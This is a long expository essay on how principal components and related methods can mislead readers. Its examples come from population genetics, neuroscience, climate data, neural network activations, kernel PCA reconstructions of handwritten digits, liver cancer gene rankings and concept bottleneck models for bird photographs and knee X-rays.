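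This works because the analyst already knows the sources. Someone from a third, unmixed population can also fall between the two, and the formula would then give a meaningless percentage. If the source populations are missing from the data, the information about ancestry can also disappear quickly. In one of McVean's simulations, a mixed population's first component had essentially no connection with people's ancestry after 15 generations.

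So Elhaik seems right that a plot alone can't establish an origin, but wrong to infer that the method is useless. *Race, genetics and pseudoscience* notes that these plots often appear to separate people into distinct clusters and that such methods have caused wider confusion, so readers outside the field need extra care. For example, sampling only the two villages at the ends of the row would produce two neat clusters, even though people vary gradually along it.

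### Using components without naming them

Many geneticists use components without needing to interpret them. Suppose researchers are looking for variants that affect height, and one variant happens to be common in a region where people are tall for other reasons. The variant will look as though it makes people taller. To prevent this, researchers add each person's position on the first several components to the model, so they compare people with similar ancestry. A wave that misleads someone about migrations can still work well here, because it describes how relatedness varies from place to place.

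But the components have to capture ancestry. *Adjusting for principal components can induce collider bias in genome-wide association studies* lists other things they may capture: close relatives in the sample, faults in laboratory equipment, or one small region of the genome where people inherit many variants together. If a component reflects such a region, correcting for it may fail to remove false associations and may even create them.

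To see how, let a component be the sum of two variants, $z = A + B$, and let only $B$ affect a disease, raising the risk by one unit per copy. Then

$$\text{risk} = B = z - A$$

A model that includes both $z$ and $A$ gives $A$ a weight of −1, so a harmless variant appears to protect against the disease. This is the collider bias that made a suppressor look important in the brain example. Researchers usually try to prevent it by thinning out variants that people inherit together before computing the components. The loadings could reveal the fault, since the large ones would all come from the same stretch of a chromosome, but a plot of the people wouldn't. The loadings are still worth reading here, even though nobody could learn much from them one at a time.

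### Phantom oscillations

The three-village example doesn't depend on genetics. A slowly changing brain signal is similar from one moment to the next, just as the villages were similar to their neighbors, and its principal components are also waves. Shinn (2023) demonstrated this in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* that the waves appear when signals are smooth in time or space, or when brief signals are shifted relative to one another. A neuroscientist who saw such components might report a brain rhythm that doesn't exist.

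Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a related result for physical systems on a regular grid that behave the same way everywhere. The principal components of these systems correspond to the waves of a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into regular oscillations, and mostly reflect the symmetry of the grid.

A wave-shaped component can come from a real rhythm or from smooth data with no rhythm, so we can't tell from its shape alone whether anything is oscillating. One sensible check is to simulate equally smooth data with no rhythm, run the same analysis, and see whether the components look any different.

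Dyer and Kording show more generally that very different datasets can have identical principal components. Of their three examples, one is a featureless cloud of points, another consists of several overlapping clouds, and the third traces a drawing of a dinosaur. More elaborate methods can detect structure that PCA misses, but they can also produce patterns that aren't in the data. For example, jPCA, a variant designed to find rotating patterns in brain activity, has found rotations in data that had none.

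### Components that change places

Climate scientists use PCA to find recurring patterns in weather data, such as air pressure that tends to rise in some regions while it falls in others. They have named many of these patterns, and the names make each pattern sound fixed. In *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data* (2026), Shields, DeSantis and colleagues tested how stable the patterns are across large sets of climate simulations.

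Shields and colleagues found that components can easily swap order when their variances are close. In winter air pressure over the North Atlantic, the second component is the East Atlantic pattern, with 14.9% of the variance, and the third is the Scandinavian pattern, with 11.5%. One simulation from a climate model had them in the same order, and another from the same model had them reversed. Two patterns over the South Pacific differ by only about one percentage point of variance. They changed places in 0% to 93% of simulations, depending on the climate model, though Shields and colleagues warn that these figures are very sensitive to which simulations one includes. A researcher who compared "component 2" across simulations could be comparing two different patterns.

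The sign of a component is also arbitrary. Multiplying all the loadings by −1 gives an equally valid component, so positive scores may correspond to high pressure in one analysis and low pressure in another. This is harmless if researchers notice it.

Patterns can also change over time. Shields and colleagues computed the components for sixteen overlapping 100-year periods in each of three long simulations, then compared the periods in pairs. For the North Atlantic Oscillation, the first component in that region, at least 88% of the pairs had a correlation above 0.8. For the Scandinavian pattern, the third component, between 30% and 44% did. In this region at least, the name of the first component is much more reliable than the name of the third.

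### Large variance, small importance in a neural network

Researchers who want to know what a neural network has learned often compute the principal components of its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether the top components show what the network computes. They trained small networks that took 32 inputs, each either 0 or 1, to give two answers. The easy answer was the value of one particular input. The hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were noise.

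The networks learned to give both answers perfectly on new data. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy answer accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one. In a plot of the first two components, the activations formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy answer. The hard answer was in the later components, so someone looking only at this plot might conclude that the networks had learned just the easy one.

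A made-up network with two activations shows how this can happen. The first activation is +10 or −10 depending on the easy answer, and the second is +1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The output layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 1, so both answers affect the output equally. But the first activation has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so the first principal component holds 99% of the variance and contains no information about the hard answer. An analyst who looks only at the activations won't see the output weights that offset this difference in scale.

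The order of learning explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard answer first, the gap narrowed, though the easy answer still dominated. A network can also represent the hard answer in more ways, since it may represent various combinations of the four inputs on the way to it. When they trained on the hard answer first and also counted the variance due to any pattern of those four inputs, the gap disappeared. They found similar biases in image and language networks, but report that the network's design, the training method and the task interact, and can sometimes reverse the bias.

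These tasks are artificial, chosen so that the researchers knew what the network had to compute. They are good evidence that a component's variance can be this poor a guide to its importance, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in large networks trained on ordinary data. A researcher could test whether a component matters by changing it inside the network and observing the output, as with any other input.

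### Rotated, sparse and spatially corrected components

*Rotation* is one of several methods that try to make components easier to interpret. It keeps the space that the chosen components span but picks new axes within it, usually so that each axis has a few large loadings and many small ones. In the example with two correlated features, rotating both components by 45 degrees gives back $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the model is again $2x_1$. But the new axes have a correlation of 0.8, so they no longer divide the variance into uncorrelated parts. If the analyst has already dropped the second component, only one axis remains, and rotation can't recover $x_1$ and $x_2$. Rotating Elhaik's plot would still leave black in the middle of the triangle.

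Shields and colleagues say that rotating the principal components of climate data gives more compact, interpretable patterns, but that the main drawback is the subjective choice of how to rotate them. Even after rotation, the results depend on which part of the globe the researcher includes.

*Sparse* components have mostly zero loadings, so a reader has fewer inputs to consider. Suppose we allow only one feature per component in the same example. Both features have a variance of 1, so the method could pick either. If it picks $x_1$, the model is exactly right. If it picks $x_2$, the best model is $1.6x_2$, which explains 64% of the target's variance but uses only the feature that has no effect. The sparse version is easier to read than the original component, but it could mislead a reader even more about the relation. Shields and colleagues add that sparse components need tuning and are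 sensitive to noise.

Researchers can also fix the components in advance. Climate scientists can compute patterns from real observations and then measure how strongly each simulation shows them, which keeps the components from swapping order or flipping sign. McVean's ancestry shares are calculated in a similar way, with the source populations fixing the component before anyone else is placed on it. Fixing the components works less well if the patterns change, as they may in a warmer climate.

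For the waves in genetic maps, Frichot and colleagues developed a correction called spatial factor analysis. It assumes that some of the similarity between people comes simply from living near each other, and that this part fades with distance. Their model for two people at squared distance $d$ is

$$\text{similarity due to distance} = e^{-d/\theta}$$

where $\theta$ sets how quickly the similarity fades. The method accounts for this similarity before it extracts the components. On the simulated row of 100 sites, a small $\theta$ flattened only the third wave, a larger one flattened the second as well, and a still larger one flattened all three.

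The correction can also reveal separate groups that the waves hide. Frichot and colleagues simulated two populations with a barrier between them. Ordinary PCA gave a horseshoe in which the populations were hard to separate, while the corrected version showed two distinct groups. A sparse method also found the two groups, but on the row without a barrier it split the gradual variation into false clusters.

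Frichot and colleagues then analyzed 418 people from 27 populations in Central and East Asia. The ordinary plot was a continuous horseshoe, and the corrected one had a clear gap between Central and East Asians, with the Uyghur and Hazara in between. But the result depends on $\theta$, and they chose it with a statistic that measures how well the plot separates groups, which favors finding a gap. The sparse method, which doesn't use $\theta$, found the same main division when it was limited to two components, so the gap probably isn't just a product of that choice. With three components, the sparse method produced shapes that they could not interpret.

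## Liver cancer genes and handwritten digits: tracing kernel components back to inputs

An ordinary principal component has loadings that show which inputs it combines and in what proportions, but a kernel principal component does not. Researchers use kernel components because many relations are curved or bent, and ordinary components can only follow straight lines. *A New Framework for Multi-Line Analysis Combined Kernel PCA and Kernel SHAP* (2026) gives an example from the galaxy NGC 1068, where the emissions of two molecules rise together along two different lines. Ordinary components follow one line and miss the other, while kernel components can represent both. But astronomers can't tell directly which molecules a kernel component depends on.

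### The kernel trick

A kernel takes two cases and returns a number for how similar they are. That number always equals an inner product (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results) in some feature space. A simple example squares the ordinary inner product of two cases, $x$ and $z$, with two inputs each:

$$(x_1z_1 + x_2z_2)^2 = x_1^2z_1^2 + (\sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2)(\sqrt{2}\,z_1z_2) + x_2^2z_2^2$$

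The right-hand side is an inner product over three new features, $x_1^2$, $\sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. For example, the inner product of the cases (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 5, and its square is 25. The inner product of their new features is 9 + 12 + 4, which is also 25.

The shortcut saves a lot of work when there are many inputs. The liver cancer study described below has 54,613 gene measurements, which would give about 1.5 billion squares and pairwise products, but the kernel still needs only one inner product and one multiplication. Any method that uses the data only through inner products, such as PCA, can use this *kernel trick* to work in the larger space without computing its coordinates.

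The three features above are easy to name. The features behind the most popular kernel, the Gaussian, are not:

$$k(x,z) = e^{-\gamma\lVert x-z\rVert^2} = e^{-\gamma\lVert x\rVert^2}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert z\rVert^2}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{(2\gamma)^n}{n!}(x\cdot z)^n$$

This similarity is 1 for identical cases and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows, with $\gamma$ setting how quickly it falls. The sum contains every power of the inner product, and each power adds its own features, just as the square added three. There are therefore infinitely many coordinates, though one could write a formula for any single one.

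### Coefficients for cases instead of features

Sanz, Valim and colleagues (2018), in *SVM-RFE*, study how to rank inputs for a support vector machine, a classifier that often uses kernels. Its output has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,k(x_i, x) + b$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th training case and $b$ is a constant. The model has one coefficient per training case and none per input. Kernel principal components have the same form. To find them, one computes the similarity of every pair of training cases, centers the resulting table and takes its eigenvectors. In the liver study, each component has 257 coefficients, one per tissue sample, and no weight for any gene.

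If the kernel is the plain inner product, the coefficients can be converted into weights on the inputs:

$$\sum_i c_i\,(x_i \cdot x) = \Big(\sum_i c_i x_i\Big)\cdot x$$

The bracket holds one weight per input, as in the wage model. The Gaussian kernel doesn't allow this step, because $x$ is inside an exponential together with each $x_i$.

The coefficients can still mean something to a person who knows the training cases. A doctor might recognize the patients with the largest coefficients and see what they have in common. *Interpretable Feature Interaction via Statistical Self-supervised Learning on Tabular Data* (Zhang and Xiong, 2025) classifies sparse kernel PCA, a variant of the method, as offering "sample influence" rather than "feature attribution". Sample influence is little use to a biologist who wants to know which genes to study.

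### Two rings

A small example shows what a kernel and a good named feature can each do. In *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, N'konzi and Klus (2026) placed 375 points on a ring of radius 1.0 and another 375 on a ring of radius 0.3 inside it, then added a little noise. No straight line separates the rings, and ordinary PCA doesn't help, since with two inputs it only rotates the picture. With a Gaussian kernel and $\gamma = 10$, a straight line can separate them in a plot of the first two kernel components.

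This is probably because the rings are nearly unrelated groups in the kernel's feature space. If we ignore the noise, the average similarity is 0.33 between two points on the inner ring, 0.09 between two points on the outer ring, and only 0.001 between points on different rings.

But one named feature separates the rings too:

$$r = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$$

Here $r$ is a point's distance from the center, and the point belongs to the outer ring if $r$ is above 0.65. Anyone can read this rule, check it on a new point and see how much margin it leaves (0.35 on either side, about seven times the noise). The squared kernel contains the same rule, because $r^2$ is the sum of its first and third features. But a person has to think of the feature first. A plot is enough to suggest it when there are only two inputs, but with thousands of genes, nobody knows which combination to try. A kernel can find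 structure without anyone specifying the combination.

A reader might hope to interpret a kernel component by checking how it varies with each input, which would give it something like ordinary loadings. The rings show how this can fail. Suppose a component depends only on the distance from the center, with a score of +1 on the outer ring and −1 on the inner one. Every point $(x_1, x_2)$ has a partner on the opposite side, $(-x_1, -x_2)$, with the same score. When we multiply inputs by scores and add up, the partners cancel. For the four points on the horizontal axis, the sum for $x_1$ is

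$$(1)(1) + (-1)(1) + (0.3)(-1) + (-0.3)(-1) = 0$$

The same happens for $x_2$. In real data, noise and uneven sampling make the loadings close to zero rather than exactly zero. A reader would conclude that neither input matters, although together they determine the component completely. Replacing $x_1$ with its square gives 1 + 1 − 0.09 − 0.09 = 1.82 for the same four points, so the relation is easy to see once somebody has chosen the right feature. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, notes more generally that inputs can have a curved relationship and still have zero covariance.

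### Getting back to an input

Another way to interpret kernel components is to turn them back into something a person can look at. For example, to clean up a noisy image of a handwritten digit, someone can compute its kernel components, keep the largest and drop the rest, which they hope are mostly noise. The result is a point in the feature space. To see it, they need an image that corresponds to that point, called a *pre-image*.

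An exact pre-image often doesn't exist. With the squared kernel, the input (1, 0) has the features (1, 0, 0) and the input (0, 1) has the features (0, 0, 1). The point halfway between these feature vectors is (0.5, 0, 0.5). An input with those features would need $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ both equal to 0.5, but then the middle feature would be 0.71 or −0.71 instead of 0. One can only find an input whose features come close. Here every point on the circle of radius 0.71 around the origin comes equally close, so even the best approximation isn't unique.

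The earliest methods, from the late 1990s, search for the closest input step by step. According to N'konzi and Klus, this can be numerically unstable, and the answer can depend on where the search starts. In 2004, Kwok and Tsang proposed locating the unknown input by its distances from known training cases. This is possible with a Gaussian kernel because the distance between two points in the feature space determines the distance between the original inputs.

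Also in 2004, Bakır, Weston and Schölkopf trained a second kernel model to predict an image from its component scores, using the training images and their scores as examples. The scikit-learn library uses this method. Its drawback for a reader is that the picture depends on a second opaque model as well as on the components.

N'konzi and Klus replace the second model with a formula:

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + \sum_{j} z_j\,\ell_j, \qquad \ell_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,(x_i - \bar{x})$$

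Here $\bar{x}$ is the average training case, $z_j$ is the new case's score on component $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is that component's coefficient on training case $i$. The vector $\ell_j$ has one entry per input, so for digits it is an image. A reconstructed digit is the average image plus the sum of the component images, each multiplied by its score.

The derivation uses a basic property of kernel feature spaces: they contain functions of the input, and the inner product of a case's features with one of these functions gives the function's value for that case. If one of the functions returns the first input, an inner product recovers that input, and the same holds for the other inputs. The squared kernel above lacks these functions, but adding 1 before squaring adds $x_1$ and $x_2$ to its features. The Gaussian kernel meets a weaker version of the condition, because its functions can approximate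 any continuous function as closely as one likes.

N'konzi and Klus also prove that no other linear map from scores to inputs has a smaller squared error on the training cases. When the kernel is the plain inner product, the formula, unlike the learned map, gives the ordinary PCA reconstruction.

On the rings, they reconstructed test points from all the components. Their formula preserved both rings, while the learned map put some points on the wrong one. But the formula's $\ell_j$ is the linear loading from the ring example, which is zero for a component that depends only on distance from the center. Such a component adds nothing to any reconstruction. Used alone, it would put every reconstructed point at the center, even though it separates the rings perfectly. The formula preserved the rings in the experiment because other components encode where each point lies.

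### Handwritten digits

For a more realistic test, N'konzi and Klus used the USPS collection of handwritten digits, with 2,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing. They added different amounts of noise to the images and measured how far each reconstruction was from the clean original. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000. Its last rows use their formula with the plain inner product, which is equivalent to ordinary PCA.

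| Components kept | Method | No noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Gaussian kernel, learned map | 3.1 | 6.2 | 17 | 41 |
| 50 | Gaussian kernel, formula | 5.5 | 7.4 | 17 | 41 |
| 50 | Ordinary PCA | 5.3 | 7.3 | 17 | 42 |
| 100 | Gaussian kernel, learned map | 0.66 | 4.1 | 16 | 45 |
| 100 | Gaussian kernel, formula | 1.1 | 4.1 | 16 | 45 |
| 100 | Ordinary PCA | 0.59 | 4.1 | 17 | 45 |

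On clean digits, the older learned map has about 44% less error than the new formula at 50 components. This makes sense because the learned map can fit curved relationships that the formula can't. The advantage disappears as the noise grows. At the highest noise level, every method does worse with 100 components than with 50, presumably because the extra components let more noise through.

The learned map also depends more on the settings. On MNIST, a larger collection of digits, N'konzi and Klus varied the Gaussian kernel's *bandwidth*, the distance over which similarity fades. With a bandwidth of 5, the learned map's error was 0.12 and the formula's was 0.014. With a bandwidth of 40, the learned map had the lower error, at 0.0047 to 0.0062. But the formula was on average 160 times faster for 2,000 test digits from the smaller collection.

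The comparison with ordinary PCA is less flattering to kernels in general. With 100 components, ordinary PCA has the lowest error on clean digits and is about level with the kernel methods on noisy ones. One likely reason is the wide kernel, since the USPS experiment also used a bandwidth of 40. When $\gamma\lVert x-z\rVert^2$ is small, the exponential is close to a straight line:

$$e^{-\gamma\lVert x-z\rVert^2} \approx 1 - \gamma\lVert x-z\rVert^2$$

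Alvarez proves that Gaussian kernel components converge to ordinary ones as the bandwidth grows. With a very wide kernel, similarity depends only on squared distance, which is all that ordinary PCA uses. If such a kernel is the best choice for some data, an analyst might as well use ordinary PCA, which also gives readable loadings.

### What a reconstructed image shows

A reconstruction shows what the kept components preserve together. If a 7 loses its crossbar, either those components don't capture the crossbar or the reconstruction method can't recover it. The method affects the result, since the table shows different errors for the two Gaussian kernel reconstructions even though both start from the same scores. A learned map can also add detail typical of the training digits, whether or not the original digit had it.

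It is harder to learn what a single component means. With N'konzi and Klus's formula, raising component 3's score by one always adds the same image, $\ell_3$, whichever digit one starts from. But the score depends nonlinearly on the pixels, so darkening the same pixel can raise it for one digit and lower it for another. The image $\ell_3$ captures only the linear part of this relation, and the rings show that this part can be zero for the component that matters most.

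### Ranking genes by their slopes

A different approach is to ask how much a component would change if one input changed slightly. Kernel components have no weights on inputs, but they do have slopes. For the Gaussian kernel, the slope of component $k$ with respect to input $j$ is

$$w_{jk}(x) = -2\gamma\sum_i \alpha_{ik}\,k(x_i,x)\,(x_j - x_{ij})$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of input $j$ for training case $i$. The slope differs from case to case, unlike an ordinary loading.

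Reverter, Vegas and Oller (2014), in *Kernel-PCA data integration with enhanced interpretability*, drew these slopes as arrows on a plot of the first two components. Each arrow starts at one case and shows which way that case would move if the input increased. They tried this on data from 40 mice, some of which lacked a gene involved in processing fat. The arrows for one gene, AOX, pointed toward the normal mice, and those for another, CAR1, toward the mice lacking the gene. Both results agreed with earlier analyses. In an artificial example with six inputs, the arrows for a pure-noise input had no common direction. However, the reader has to choose which inputs to draw, and looking through thousands of arrow plots is impractical.

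Briscik, Dillies and Déjean (2023), in *Improvement of variables interpretability in kernel PCA*, turned the arrows into a ranking. For each input, they take the length of its arrow at each case and average over all $n$ cases:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sqrt{\sum_k w_{jk}(x)^2}$$

This method works on the rings, where linear loadings failed. Suppose a component equals the distance from the center. At the point (0.8, 0.6), its slopes are 0.8 for the first input and 0.6 for the second. At the opposite point they are −0.8 and −0.6, so averaging the slopes over the whole ring would again give zero. Averaging their absolute values instead gives both inputs a score of about 0.64. An input that had no effect on the component would get 0.

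The score still doesn't show how the inputs matter. A component equal to the product $x_1x_2$ would also give both inputs the same score, so a reader can see that the inputs are equally important but not whether a component measures distance or a product.

### Liver cancer

Briscik and colleagues applied the ranking to a public liver cancer dataset of 257 tissue samples, each with 54,613 gene measurements. According to *Unveiling complex patterns*, the samples come from 152 tumors, 91 pieces of nearby tissue from liver cancer patients, and 14 patients whose colorectal cancer had spread. Briscik and colleagues describe the data as 257 patients and 54,613 genes, which isn't quite right. Some patients probably contributed two samples, and the measurements include repeats, since the gene ADAM10 ranks both tenth and thirteenth.

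The first two kernel components separated tumors from other tissue fairly clearly, although the method never saw which samples were tumors. The ranking took about eleven minutes on this data. These are some of the results, with scores multiplied by 1,000:

| Rank | Gene | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARPC5 | 0.428 | 0.130 |
| 2 | TTC36 | 0.426 | 0.113 |
| 5 | CDK1 | 0.418 | 0.115 |
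| 7 | CLEC4G | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| 8 | CRHBP | 0.417 | 0.126 |
| 25 | GPM6A | 0.410 | 0.124 |
| 54,613 | RHAG | 0.051 | 0.098 |

Scores differ widely between the top and bottom genes, but the top 25 run only from 0.410 to 0.428, and the genes in seventh and eighth place have the same score to six decimal places. The standard deviations describe how much a gene's slope varies from sample to sample. With 257 samples, a standard deviation of 0.13 gives the average slope a standard error of roughly 0.008, about ten times the average difference of 0.0008 between neighboring genes in the top 25. This calculation is rough because the samples aren't fully independent and the same samples determine every gene's score, but it suggests that a different set of patients could easily reshuffle the top 25.

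The ranking is therefore better evidence that these genes have large slopes than that ARPC5 matters more than CDK1. The cutoff at 25 is also arbitrary. To check the order, one could repeat the analysis on resampled patients and see which genes stay near the top. Briscik and colleagues split the data randomly five times and found that the genes chosen on one part let kernel PCA explain a similar share of the variance on the other part. This supports the list as a whole, but they don't report whether individual genes kept their ranks.

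They also compared their ranking with random ones. Kernel PCA separated the samples into two groups more cleanly with only the top-ranked genes than with the same number of randomly ranked genes. This is useful evidence for the ranking, although a ranking doesn't have to be very good to beat a random one.

### Is published biology a good check?

Briscik and colleagues then searched the medical literature for the 24 top genes and found published links to cancer for 18. For example, TTC36 seems to suppress liver tumors and is less active in them, while CDK1 is more active in several cancers and is linked to a worse outlook. The top-ranked gene, ARPC5, was one of four that showed no difference between tumors and other tissue. Briscik and colleagues suggest that these four may explain other variation or interact with the cancer genes, and they recommend following up with an expert.

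The count of 18 out of 24 is hard to judge without knowing how many genes on a random list would also qualify. *Use of Publication Dynamics to Distinguish Cancer Genes and Bystander Genes* reports a count by de Magalhães, who found that of the 17,371 human genes with at least one paper in the PubMed database, 87.7% have at least one that mentions cancer. At that rate, about 21 of 24 randomly chosen genes would have such a paper. A mention is much weaker than the links Briscik and colleagues describe, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But someone who searched hard enough could probably find something about cancer for almost any list of genes.

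Breast cancer research has had a similar problem. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* compared 47 published sets of genes with random sets of the same size, and found that most sets of both kinds had a real association with survival. Only 18 of the published sets predicted survival better than 95% of the random sets, and 11 did worse than the typical random set.

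The more specific findings are better evidence. The arrows show CDK1 expression rising toward the tumors and TTC36 expression falling, as expected from the literature, and a random gene would match the expected direction only by chance. But tumor versus healthy tissue is probably the biggest difference in this dataset, so a simple comparison of the two groups might have found many of the same genes. A stronger test would be to give someone a mix of top-ranked and randomly chosen genes, without saying which is which, and count the links they find to liver cancer in each group.

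### Mixed results on benchmarks

Briscik and colleagues also tested the ranking on three other gene datasets whose patients fall into known groups. They kept only the top-ranked genes, clustered the patients with a standard algorithm, and checked how well the clusters matched the groups. The table gives *normalized mutual information*, which is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the groups and 1 if they match perfectly. The Laplacian score and NDFS rank genes without using kernels, and the permutation method ranks genes by how much shuffling each gene's values changes the kernel's similarities.

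| Dataset | Genes kept | Laplacian score | NDFS | Permutation | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma (50 patients) | 150 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Glioma | 300 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Carcinom (174 patients) | 150 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Carcinom | 300 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPL93 (165 patients) | 150 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| GPL93 | 300 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

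The slope method comes last in three of the six rows and first in one. It does better on accuracy, the paper's other measure, where it leads or ties for first in several comparisons. But with ten genes on Glioma, its accuracy was 0.42, below the other methods' average of 0.45, so the abstract's claim that it equals or exceeds that average isn't true in every case. Its clearest advantage is speed. On GPL93 it took 40 seconds, while the permutation method took almost five hours.

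These tests measure whether the chosen genes reproduce known groups of patients, while the slopes are meant to describe the kernel components. A gene ranking could describe those components perfectly and still do badly on the tests if the components reflect something other than the groups.

### Changing the inputs and watching the output

Inputs to a kernel model can also be ranked by experiment. Sanz and colleagues vary one input across its range, hold the others at their averages, and record how much the classifier's output changes. Inputs that change the output more rank higher. In their simulations, this generally found the relevant inputs better than three other methods, including one based on arrows. Plotting the output against the input also shows the shape of the relation. On the rings, moving the first input from −1 to 1 with the second held at 0 would take a point from the outer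 ring through the inner one and out again, so the plot would show the output changing and then changing back.

Holding the other inputs at their averages can hide interactions, though. If the output were the product $x_1x_2$ and both averages were zero, varying either input alone would leave the output at zero, so both inputs would look irrelevant. The slope method avoids this mistake because it measures slopes at the actual cases.

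For the galaxy, *A New Framework for Multi-Line Analysis Combined Kernel PCA and Kernel SHAP* uses SHAP to divide each component's score among 13 kinds of molecular emission, separately for each of 683 small regions. This links the scores back to emission that astronomers can name, and 13 attributions per region are few enough to draw as maps. The attributions have the limits described in the section on brain recordings, so a large attribution doesn't establish that a molecule is related to whatever physical process the component reflects.

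### Replacing the component with a short formula

Zhang and Xiong try to express a kernel component as a readable formula. Their method, Spofe, first computes the kernel components. It then builds candidate terms from the inputs, including their squares and pairwise products, and searches for the few that best predict the component scores. On the rings, a successful search would pick $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, recovering the squared distance from the center.

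To avoid picking terms by chance, Spofe gives each one a knockoff copy that has no real connection to the component. A term scores high only if it predicts the component better than its knockoff does. Zhang and Xiong prove that, for a single component, this keeps the expected share of false picks below a level the user chooses. The proof doesn't cover combining the scores from many components into Spofe's final ranking, so they evaluate that step by experiment.

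The number of candidate terms grows quickly with the number of inputs. In their experiments, Zhang and Xiong cut each dataset to 20 to 25 inputs, which gave 231 to 351 candidates. The liver data would give about 1.5 billion, so a researcher would have to discard nearly all the genes before the search.

The formula can be shorter for some data than for others. The table shows the accuracy of random forests trained on different inputs for two classification tasks, one on web search results and one on particle physics. Where there are several kernels, the table gives the best result.

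| Inputs to the random forest | Web search (Yahoo) | Particle physics (Higgs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Spofe terms | 49.0% | 64.6% |
| 20 Spofe terms | 52.7% | 65.6% |
| 150 Spofe terms | 53.1% | 75.1% |
| Kernel components | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Sparse kernel components | 51.9% | 75.6% |

On the web search data, 20 terms do slightly better than the kernel components. But a random forest trained on the 25 original inputs reaches 52.8%, so neither the kernel nor the formula adds much there. On the physics data, Spofe needs about 150 terms to come close to the best kernel result, and cutting them to 20 lowers the result by almost ten percentage points. Some other classifiers, such as a small neural network, also do better there with kernel components than with any number of Spofe terms tested. Each of the 150 terms has a plain meaning, such as the product of two measured quantities, but few people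 could keep that many in mind at once.

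## Bird photographs and knee X-rays: named concepts inside an image model

A photograph is hard to read as data even without a kernel. Each pixel has an exact meaning, the brightness of one point, but it reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows. If the photographer turns the camera slightly, the same bird falls on different pixels and nearly every input changes, so the weight on a single pixel is of little use to a reader.

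A model can first predict properties of a bird, such as its wing color or beak shape, and then work out the species from those properties alone. Researchers call such a property a *concept*. Nobody can check a model on every possible image, and Barbiero and colleagues see concepts as a way around this problem. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, and checking one combination covers every image that shares it. This works only if the concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the label and the rest of the model receives only the yes-or-no answers. Image models often break both conditions.

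### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a simple recipe for turning an ordinary image network into one that works through concepts. They shrink one layer until it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to predict its concept. The model then has two parts:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\hat{c}$ holds the predicted concepts and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label. Someone has to label the concepts in the training images, but not in new ones.

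There are three ways to train the two parts. *Independent* training fits $g$ to predict concepts from images and $f$ to predict labels from the *true* concepts, and connects them only afterwards. *Sequential* training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to its predictions, so $f$ can adapt to the mistakes $g$ makes. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimizing

$$\text{label error} + \lambda \times \text{concept error}$$

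With a small $\lambda$, training can distort the concepts if that improves the label.

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in grades, for the knee X-rays and the share of bird photographs the models misidentified.

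| Model | Knee error | Birds wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the bird photographs, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points.

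The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong. Koh and colleagues also used a *probe* to look for the same concepts in the ordinary network. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to test what information they hold. The probe got 9% wrong, so training a model on the concepts worked better than searching for them later.

Concepts also helped when backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new scenes, giving each species its own kind of place in training and then shuffling the pairings for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. Several species share a concept such as a black wing, so that concept appears against many backgrounds in training. They warn that another set of concepts might not give the same protection.

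### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that concept's value and let the model recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting just two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, since its second part was trained on true concept values. But in a joint model with a small $\lambda$, corrections made the grades slightly less accurate.

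The bird corrections look more effective than they would be in practice. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority's value. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, all of them were given that label. "Correcting" the wing color of an unusual crow therefore supplies the color of a typical crow, which is partly a hint about the species. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) found that a classifier given the true values of the bird concepts identifies every species correctly. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the corrections use these species-wide values and because human experts would sometimes make mistakes.

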